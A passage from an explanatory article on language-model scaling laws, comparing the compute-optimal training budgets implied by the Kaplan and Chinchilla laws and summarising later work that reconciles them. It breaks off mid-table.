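# Compute-Optimal and Convergence Training Budgets in Language-Model Scaling Laws

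## What do scaling laws measure, and what is a training budget?

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computation used in training. The best-known scaling laws for language models cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. A training budget is the amount of computation set aside for pretraining. Developers fit scaling laws on small runs, then use them to choose the model size and training length for a large run, which they can usually afford only once.

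Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how models improve with more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed that a language model's error falls predictably with model size, data and computation over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and their recommendation for how much text to train a model of a given size on was quite different from Kaplan et al.'s. These are the two most influential papers in the field, and most of its vocabulary still comes from them.

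### Loss, size and data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used averaged 1.4 tokens per word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) define the cross-entropy loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true next word. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A model's loss is the average over many tokens, preferably from text it did not train on.

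A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. One that spread its guesses evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model gives the right token an average probability of about 13.5%, where the average is a geometric mean, so a few very bad guesses lower it a lot. No model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives a minimum of 1.69 nats for their data.

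Losses are comparable only when the test text and the tokenizer are the same. A vocabulary of longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse at predicting the text, so some researchers report bits per byte instead. Loss is a decent measure for comparing runs on one corpus, but a poor predictor of whether a model will do well on a particular task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss had equal capabilities if they had trained on the same data. The review also cites a finding that as few as 39% of individual tasks improve reliably with scale.

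The size of a model, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters. They are a larger share in models with 4 to 34 million parameters, but even there Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable scaling law from each.

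The amount of training, D, is the number of tokens the model processes. Unless stated otherwise, D includes repeats, since a repeated token takes as much computation as a new one, even though the model learns less from it. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 survey of training compute, lists image-recognition models that went through the same 1.2 million pictures 90 or 128 times, but language models have mostly trained on text they see once. In single-epoch training, each batch is new to the model, so the loss during training is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on this. The epoch count can differ between parts of one corpus, and the main 1.4-trillion-token run by Hoffmann and colleagues went over Wikipedia 3.4 times and used only 13% of the available GitHub code.

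The last piece of vocabulary is the power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For models trained on ample text until the loss had almost stopped falling, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

where L is the loss in nats. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. By this formula a model with 1 billion parameters reaches 2.38 nats, one with 2 billion reaches 2.25, and one with 4 billion reaches 2.14. Each step takes 5% off the loss and costs twice as many parameters as the step before. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger, which is one way to see why people in this field argue about small differences in exponents. A pure power law also can't hold forever, since it would eventually go below the floor that the unpredictability of language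 imposes. Hoffmann and colleagues' law therefore adds a constant for the floor and applies power laws only to the loss above it.

### Counting the compute

Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) used in training. A simple rule gives an estimate of C from N and D. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose computation is mostly multiplication of large matrices of parameters. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

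The model then has to learn from its error, and the calculation for that runs backward through the layers. It costs twice as much. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide to training large models, gives the reason. At each matrix the computer needs one product to find how the loss would change with the matrix's parameters, and a further product of the same size to find how the loss would change with the matrix's inputs, because the layer before can't do its own calculation without that. This makes 4 operations per parameter per token going backward. With the 2 going forward, the total is

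C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 billion operations per token, or 1.2 × 10^20 in total. Hoffmann and colleagues' table lists nearly the same values for a model of this size, 1.21 × 10^20 operations and 20.2 billion tokens.

Numbers like that are hard to picture, so many papers use the petaflop-day, or PF-day, which is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations per second for 24 hours. One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, and the example run comes to about 1.4 PF-days. Real hardware runs below its peak speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to counting compute for its database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50% of peak speed. At 30% utilization, an Nvidia V100, an older data-center chip with a peak of 125 trillion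 operations per second, would need about 37 days for the example run.

The 6ND rule is accurate enough for planning. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations layer by layer for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The rule mainly omits the computation for attention, the step that compares each token with the other tokens in its context. For a typical layout, How To Scale Your Model estimates the ratio of this computation to all the rest as the context length divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). At a width of 4,096, attention therefore adds one eighth to the rest of the computation when the context is 4,096 tokens, and doubles the total when it is 32,768.

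A mixture-of-experts model contains many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. N in 6ND should therefore count only the active parameters, those used on a given token, which is how Epoch AI counts them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts of which each token uses four. Headlines usually give the total parameter count, but using it for that layer would overstate the compute of its experts by a factor of 32.

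### Choosing a size and choosing a duration

Because 6ND ties the three quantities together, fixing one of them still leaves a choice about the other two. Suppose a team can use 1.2 × 10^20 operations, with no other constraint. It could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, a 250-million-parameter model on 80 billion, or a 4-billion-parameter model on 5 billion. The smallest model would have plenty of training text but little capacity to learn from it, while the largest would finish training long before it had used its capacity. The best size lies somewhere between such extremes.

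Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine amounts of compute, trained models of many sizes at each, and found that the loss was always lowest at an intermediate size. To test this result at scale, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took roughly the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory that had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The best size also grows with the compute budget. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of five Romanian language models, the smaller models do better at low compute because they can train on more tokens with the same number of operations, and the larger ones overtake them as compute grows.

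If a model's size is fixed, perhaps because it has to fit on a phone, the remaining choice is how long to train it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports the loss of a 778-million-parameter transformer trained on three amounts of fresh text: 2.205 nats at 12.5 tokens per parameter, 2.088 at 50, and 2.045 at 100. The loss kept falling over this range instead of reaching a minimum, although the gain per doubling of text shrank from 0.059 nats between the first two amounts to 0.043 between the last two.

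The fitted laws behave the same way. In Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, the part of the loss that comes from limited training is a power of D, which shrinks with every additional token and never reaches zero. For a model of fixed size with unlimited fresh text, more training therefore always lowers the predicted loss, so an "optimal" amount of training has to be defined by more than low loss.

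The *compute-optimal budget* of a 1-billion-parameter model is the amount of compute at which no other size would reach a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' answer is the 1.2 × 10^20 operations of the worked example, and the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this result. The model keeps improving past that point, but a bigger model would reach a lower loss with the same compute. With four times the budget, for instance, the team could train the 1-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens or a 2-billion-parameter model on 40 billion, since both runs use 4.8 × 10^20 operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which favors the 2-billion-parameter run.

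The *convergence budget* is the compute needed to bring a model of a given size close to the lowest loss that the law allows for that size. "Close" needs a tolerance, such as 2%, because the predicted loss approaches its limit but never reaches it. Under the heading "Convergence is inefficient", Kaplan and colleagues argued that when compute is the only constraint, one should train a larger model and stop well short of convergence. Hoffmann and colleagues agreed, but would stop much later.

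Confusing the two budgets can lead to large planning errors. The 20-token rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers who expect to serve a model to many users often train far beyond it, since a small model is cheaper to run. Meta's open model Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, or about 95 times its compute-optimal budget by the rule. This does not show that Meta wasted compute, and the model is not far outside the norm. Huang and colleagues collected the published figures for 257 base models, and the median dense model (one without experts) with 1 to 10 billion parameters had trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter.

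Forecasters often know either a model's size or its training compute and want to infer the other. Epoch AI extrapolates that around 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold refers to the compute developers actually use, which doesn't determine model size on its own. 10^26 operations would train a dense model of about 900 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 130 billion at 1,040. The uncertainty is greater when inferring compute from size. For a planned 10-billion-parameter model, a forecaster would estimate 1.2 × 10^22 operations by assuming the compute-optimal budget, but 6.2 × 10^23 by assuming the company trains as long as is now typical for small models, a 52-fold difference.

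## Which budget is compute-optimal for a model of a given size?

A scaling law gives the model size that reaches the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Solving that relation for compute gives the compute-optimal budget for a model of a given size. The laws of Hoffmann et al. and Kaplan et al. give almost the same budget for a model with 1 billion parameters, but for one with 1 trillion parameters, the Hoffmann et al. budget is about 80 times larger.

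### A law with two removable penalties

Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of text would have. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, the gap in loss between that ideal predictor and the best possible transformer with N parameters. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, the gap in loss between that best transformer and the one produced by a single pass over D tokens. A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the final losses of the runs.

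The formula assumes that the size penalty doesn't depend on D and the training penalty doesn't depend on N. Hoffmann and colleagues justify the second assumption with a result from optimization theory that the speed at which training approaches its best solution should not depend on the number of parameters. Theory also suggests that the size penalty of a simple two-layer network should shrink roughly as 1/N^0.5, and that the training penalty should shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5. The fitted exponents are lower, at 0.34 for size (α) and 0.28 for training (β), so halving the size penalty takes nearly 8 times the parameters and halving the training penalty takes over 11 times the tokens.

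Rounding the exponents to two decimals changes the compute-optimal training length considerably. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found more precise values in comments that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in their paper's source files: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it is 44 billion tokens with the rounded exponents and 29 billion with the more precise ones.

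### Balancing size against training

Suppose the compute C is fixed. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which must be C/(6N). Putting this into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the size penalty and raises the training penalty. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N and putting D back in gives the condition for the optimum:

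αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the loss by 1% of αA/N^α, and the missing tokens raise it by 1% of βB/D^β. At the optimum, the decrease and increase are equal. If the decrease is bigger, the team should choose a larger model, and if the increase is bigger, a smaller one.

Combining the condition with 6ND = C gives the best size and the best number of tokens for any amount of compute:

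N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (C/6)^b / G

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). The longer constants give G = 1.30, a = 0.46 and b = 0.54. The two exponents always add up to 1, because N and D together have to use up exactly the compute available. Data gets the larger share here because β is smaller than α: the training penalty responds more weakly to scale, so D has to grow faster than N to keep the two sides in balance.

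The compute-optimal budget for a given size comes from solving the first formula for C:

C_opt = 6 × (N/G)^(1/a) ≈ 6 × (N/1.30)^2.19

The compute-optimal budget for a model with 1 billion parameters is 1.75 × 10^20 operations and 29 billion tokens, close to the 27.1 billion tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' table for this fit. The table below uses the same law to compare five models that each take 1.75 × 10^20 operations to train.

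| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty (nats) | Training penalty (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 117 billion | 0.58 | 0.29 | 2.56 |
| 500 million | 58 billion | 0.46 | 0.35 | 2.50 |
| 1 billion | 29 billion | 0.36 | 0.43 | 2.48 |
| 2 billion | 14.6 billion | 0.28 | 0.52 | 2.50 |
| 4 billion | 7.3 billion | 0.22 | 0.64 | 2.55 |

The 1-billion-parameter model has the lowest loss, but halving or doubling its size raises the loss by only about 0.02 nats. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own law is similarly flat, with a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needing at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give a similar range, from about 0.5 to 2.3 times the best size.

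A model's training budget can be some way from compute-optimal without wasting much compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' law, a model trained with five times its compute-optimal budget, or one fifth of it, uses only about 18% more compute than a model of the ideal size would need to reach the same loss. An error of a factor of two in the budget hardly matters if training compute is the only concern.

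### Three estimates from more than 400 runs

These conclusions all depend on the loss formula having the correct functional form. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways, only one of which uses such a formula.

One estimate comes from training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, with four runs per size, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest. They plotted the loss throughout each run against the compute used so far, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute. These lowest losses form the lower envelope of the curves. Along it, both the model size and the number of training tokens grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

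Every winning point lay in the last 15% of its run because the learning-rate schedule makes parameter updates smaller as training goes on, and a model does best near the end of its schedule. Results were clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. So a fair test of a short training budget needs runs planned to be short, because a reading taken midway through a long run makes the short budget look worse than it is.

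Another estimate comes from the runs at nine fixed amounts of compute, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. For each amount, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to final loss against model size and took its minimum as the optimal size. They then fitted a power law through the nine minima and found that optimal size grew as C^0.49 and tokens as C^0.51. The same procedure gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code from GitHub. Comparing models at equal compute in this way is still standard. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that learn from images and text together, finds its optima with the same kind of parabola.

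The parametric estimate comes from fitting the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses from both sets of experiments and then applying the algebra above. It gives exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for tokens. The fitting method gives less weight to points far from the curve, which were mostly runs with little compute, so the larger runs have the most influence on the result. At large budgets, this estimate favors smaller models than the other two do.

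A power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, but the measured optimum curves slightly. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted lines separately to the first, middle and last thirds of the envelope, the slopes differed. They took this as a sign that even smaller models might be best at very large budgets. They also had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales to check the extrapolation.

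### Twenty tokens per parameter

Hoffmann and colleagues' main table of budgets uses the training-curve estimate, and an appendix gives the other two. These are the values for four sizes:

| Parameters | Compute, training curves (operations) | Tokens, training curves | Tokens, equal-compute valleys | Tokens, parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10^20 | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
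| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10^24 | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

The training-curve column stays between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter over a thousandfold range of sizes, which is where the rule of thumb comes from. If D = 20N, then 6ND becomes

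C_opt ≈ 120 × N²

and doubling the model quadruples its compute-optimal budget. Dividing a compute budget by 120 and taking the square root gives the best model size.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is constant only if both grow with the same power of compute. The parametric fit gives them different exponents, so its ratio rises from 27 tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters to 94 at 1 trillion. At 1 trillion parameters, its budget is more than four times the one derived from training curves in the same paper. Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of this gap to a fitting program that had stopped too early, and their fit of the same formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

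In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter survives errors in the data behind it. The parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper didn't match the listed model dimensions, with errors of up to 15.2%. Refitting the law with three different versions of the counts gave a ratio of about 20 each time. Depending on the version, the ratio fell by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, which is negligible relative to the uncertainty of the fit.

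They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the level of the ratio but kept it flat across budgets. Adding a constant to every count was more harmful. It made the ratio rise or fall with scale, because a constant changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. This kind of error is realistic, since including or excluding the embeddings has roughly the same effect.

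The test covers errors in the existing data but provides little evidence about runs far larger than any in it. Besiroglu and colleagues put the plausible range at 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 operations or more. They also cite a finding by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that a lower ratio is best when the training text is of higher quality. The rule is a decent default for ordinary web text and dense models, but it becomes less reliable as runs get larger.

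### Kaplan and colleagues' law, and the batch size

Kaplan and colleagues measure training in steps. In each step the computer works out a correction to the parameters from a batch of tokens, averages it over the batch, and updates the parameters once. Their law is

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S

with N_c = 6.5 × 10^13, α_N = 0.077, S_c = 2,100 and α_S = 0.76. The first term is the converged loss for a model of size N, and there is no separate constant for the irreducible loss. The second term is the training penalty. Kaplan and colleagues fitted these constants to whole training curves, so N_c and α_N differ slightly from the values in their formula for converged models.

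The number of steps alone doesn't determine compute, because batch size varies. A larger batch gives a less noisy correction, so the model needs fewer steps, but beyond some point the extra tokens add almost nothing. For any target loss there is a minimum number of steps, which a run approaches with very large batches, and a minimum number of tokens, which it approaches with very small ones. The *critical batch size* is the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of each, a reasonable compromise between time and compute. The S in the law is the minimum number of steps.

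In an example from Kaplan and colleagues' fits, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters needs at least 5,400 steps and has a critical batch size of 2 million tokens, so it needs at least 10.8 billion tokens. Training at the critical batch size takes 10,800 steps and 21.6 billion tokens.

The idea comes from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), which shows that the critical batch size can be predicted, to within an order of magnitude, from how much the gradients vary between examples. It ranged from 20 examples for a small image model to over 10 million for the hardest task. In Kaplan and colleagues' language models, the critical batch size depended on the loss and not directly on the model's size. It doubled with every 13% decrease in loss, though they were not especially confident that this relation holds for losses far outside the range they tested.

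The derivation follows the same path as before. Compute is 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size, so S can be replaced by C/(6NB), and the task is again to find the N with the lowest loss. The critical batch size depends on the loss, which looks like a complication. At the minimum, though, a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so the batch size doesn't change either and drops out of the condition:

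α_N × (N_c/N)^α_N = α_S × (S_c/S)^α_S

This balance between size and training is the same as in Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The training penalty must equal α_N/α_S = 0.077/0.76 times the converged loss, so a compute-optimal run ends with a loss about 10% above the converged loss, whatever the model's size. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that means stopping at 2.59 nats, although the converged loss is 2.35.

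This law favors large models so strongly because of its exponents. A model ten times larger has a converged loss 16% lower, and the training penalty must also fall by 16%. Because α_S is ten times α_N, this takes only about a quarter more steps. Most of the additional tokens go into larger batches. When Kaplan and colleagues directly compared models at each amount of compute, the best model's size grew as C^0.73 and its training tokens as C^0.27. Their equations predicted an exponent of 0.71 for size.

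They also give the scale of the relation: the best size is 1.3 billion × C_min^0.73, where C_min is the compute in PF-days that the run would use with very small batches. A run at the critical batch size uses twice C_min, so the compute-optimal budget is

C_opt = 2 × (N/1.3 billion)^1.37 PF-days

For the same four sizes, this gives:

| Parameters | Tokens, Kaplan and colleagues | Compute, Kaplan and colleagues (operations) | How many times larger the budget is under Hoffmann and colleagues (training curves) |
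|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.0 |
| 10 billion | 47 billion | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.4 |
| 175 billion | 136 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 27 |
| 1 trillion | 259 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 82 |

The close agreement at 1 billion parameters is probably partly luck, since the two groups used different text and counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so their figures for larger models are extrapolations. They expected their laws to fail at around 1 trillion parameters at the latest, because their compute-optimal runs would by then use too little text to avoid overfitting. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens. That is about twice the compute-optimal amount under Kaplan and colleagues' law and one twelfth of the amount in Hoffmann and colleagues' table.

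### What ten times the compute buys

If the compute budget grows tenfold, the compute-optimal model becomes 3.2 times larger and trains on 3.2 times as many tokens, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' training-curve estimate. Under their parametric fit, it becomes 2.9 times larger and trains on 3.5 times as many tokens. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, it becomes 5.4 times larger and trains on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

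The difference grows with compute. A thousandfold increase makes the optimal model 32 times larger under the training-curve estimate and 155 times larger under Kaplan and colleagues' law. Tokens per parameter stay near 20 under the training-curve estimate, but under Kaplan and colleagues' law they fall from 20 for a 1-billion-parameter model to less than 1 for a 175-billion-parameter one.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations at 10^21 operations by training models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size and learning rate. These sizes are close to the optimum under Kaplan and colleagues' law (4.68 billion) and under the training-curve estimate (2.86 billion). The smaller model finished with the lower loss. This is one pair of runs, at a scale where the recommendations are less than a factor of two apart, but Chinchilla also outperformed the larger Gopher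 at several hundred times the compute.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gave some support to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. It measured the optimal size for models of images, video, mathematics problems, and images paired with captions. The exponent was between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain, so tokens should grow only as about N^0.4. This support is not fully independent, because the team overlapped with Kaplan's. They also did not correct for the critical batch size, which they thought would matter little for large models. For language, Hoffmann and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it includes models ten times larger and runs with schedules matched to their length. The difference in schedules also partly explains why the two laws disagree.

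### Stopping short of convergence

The balance condition explains why both papers advise stopping training before convergence. Near convergence, the last 1% of the tokens barely lowers the loss, while 1% more parameters would still lower it noticeably, so the compute is better used on a larger model. This holds for any scaling law in which a larger model always has a lower converged loss and training has diminishing returns.

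Su, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, drew the same conclusion from new data. They refitted Kaplan and colleagues' equations to the C4 web text using only ten models, none larger than 60 million parameters, and got α_N = 0.076 and α_S = 0.67. These values put the compute-optimal loss 11% above the converged loss, instead of 10%. They pointed out that stopping there differs from the common practice of choosing the largest model the budget allows and training it until it converges.

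In Hoffmann and colleagues' law, compute-optimal runs of larger models end closer to convergence. The training penalty at the optimum is always α/β, or 1.19, times the size penalty, but both penalties shrink as the model grows, while the irreducible loss they are added to stays the same. By the parametric fit, a compute-optimal run leaves a 1-billion-parameter model 21% above its converged loss, a 175-billion-parameter model 4.2% above, and a 1-trillion-parameter model 2.4% above.

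The 1-billion-parameter model ends up further from convergence under Hoffmann and colleagues' law than under Kaplan and colleagues', even though its compute-optimal budget under the former is at least as many tokens. This is because the converged loss for a model of this size is 2.05 nats under Hoffmann and colleagues' law and 2.35 under Kaplan and colleagues'. The losses aren't comparable because they come from different text and tokenizers, but a law with a lower converged loss leaves more room for improvement after the same amount of training.

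## Why do published laws disagree about the compute-optimal budget?

The two laws' budgets diverge as training compute C grows, because the best model size grows as C^0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' law and as C^0.50 in Hoffmann and colleagues'. Other researchers have since reproduced the larger exponent and traced it to experimental choices that distort the results for small models. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates also disagreed with each other because of a mistake in their curve fitting. Correcting these problems removes most of the disagreement, but the optimum still depends on the training text, the tokenizer and the fitting method.

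### Rebuilding Kaplan and colleagues' experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, usually rises during a short warmup and then decays toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues had used losses from partway through long runs as the losses of short runs. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that using a schedule longer than the run raises the loss, but they didn't show that it changes the best model size.

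Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding the Kaplan experiment and correcting one thing at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. With Kaplan and colleagues' settings, they got exponents of 0.84 and 0.86. The comparable figure is 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues measured before a batch-size correction lowered it to 0.73.

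The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, one of the two collections. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate that never decays.

| Setting | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, over all budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' settings | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
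| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer of the model out of their compute counts. This layer multiplies the model's internal state by a very large matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and it accounts for about 10% of the compute of the larger models and about 90% of the compute of the smallest. Without it, small models seem to need much less compute than they do, so they wrongly appear to be the best choice at low budgets. The best model size then appears to grow too steeply with the budget, which makes the fitted exponent too high.

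The warmup causes a similar problem. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate over 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. At low budgets, the best run would have ended before the warmup did, so finishing the warmup required a smaller model trained on more tokens. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter instead, and the exponent fell by another 0.1.

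Every model also used the same batch size, 524,288 tokens, so the small compute-optimal runs had only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues measured the best batch size and learning rate for models up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. They also had to adjust a setting of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns each correction into a parameter update, because the setting's usual value worked badly with small batches. With all these changes, the exponent was within 0.6% of 0.5.

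These results are fairly strong evidence against the learning-rate explanation. Matching the decay to each run only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final result, with no decay at all, agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues. Decay lowers the loss substantially, and more so at larger scales, but it doesn't change the best model size much.

Porian and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the tuned optimizer but reintroducing the long warmup and the omission of the last layer, and got an exponent of 0.717. Once batch size is accounted for, these two errors are enough to roughly reproduce Kaplan and colleagues' published 0.73. Henighan and colleagues' image and video results, which had seemed to support the higher exponent, came from experiments with the same two errors.

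There are two reasons to be cautious about Porian and colleagues' results. They tuned the optimizer at 20 tokens per parameter, which might favor runs near that ratio, although they estimated that the effect is small. Their experiments also stopped at about 2.6 × 10^19 operations. Their law, extrapolated more than 20,000-fold to Chinchilla's compute, gives a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's, but this is only agreement between two fitted laws, because nobody has measured the true optimum at that scale.

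### Counting embeddings

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, got to a similar place mostly with algebra. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, which counts all parameters, and rewrote it in terms of parameters outside the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues counted them. For the model shapes in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, the two counts are related by

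total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of non-embedding parameters. Embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, and about 5% of one with 1 billion.

After this change, the best model size is no longer a pure power of compute. Pearce and Song still fitted a power law to 20 simulated models spanning Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes, from about 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.78 with a corrected set. Their formula also gives the exponent at any particular size. With the corrected constants, it is about 0.85 at 10 million parameters, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at 1 billion, so the distortion is nearly gone at the size of a small modern model.

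They checked this on five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' schedule to Hoffmann and colleagues' raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested it would fall.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting alone, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments counting accounts for less than half of it. Their breakdown is probably more reliable because they trained with about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song, roughly as much as Kaplan and colleagues, and tested the warmup, which Pearce and Song did not consider. Both teams agree that Kaplan and colleagues' exponent is an artifact of small scale and that Hoffmann and colleagues' is about right.

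### A curve fit that stopped early

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, also differed from their other two estimates. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it implies about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed part of it from a scatter plot in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the point's color. This gave 245 runs out of more than 400. They excluded five with very high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240. The table shows standard errors in brackets.

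| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

A fitting program adjusts the constants to reduce the total error, and stops when further steps seem to make too little difference. Hoffmann and colleagues' program averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

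The same mistake made the paper's error bars too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, but each refit also stopped early, so the constants barely moved from their starting values.

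The two sets of constants give quite different budgets for large models:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | Compute (operations) | Tokens per parameter, refit | Compute (operations) |
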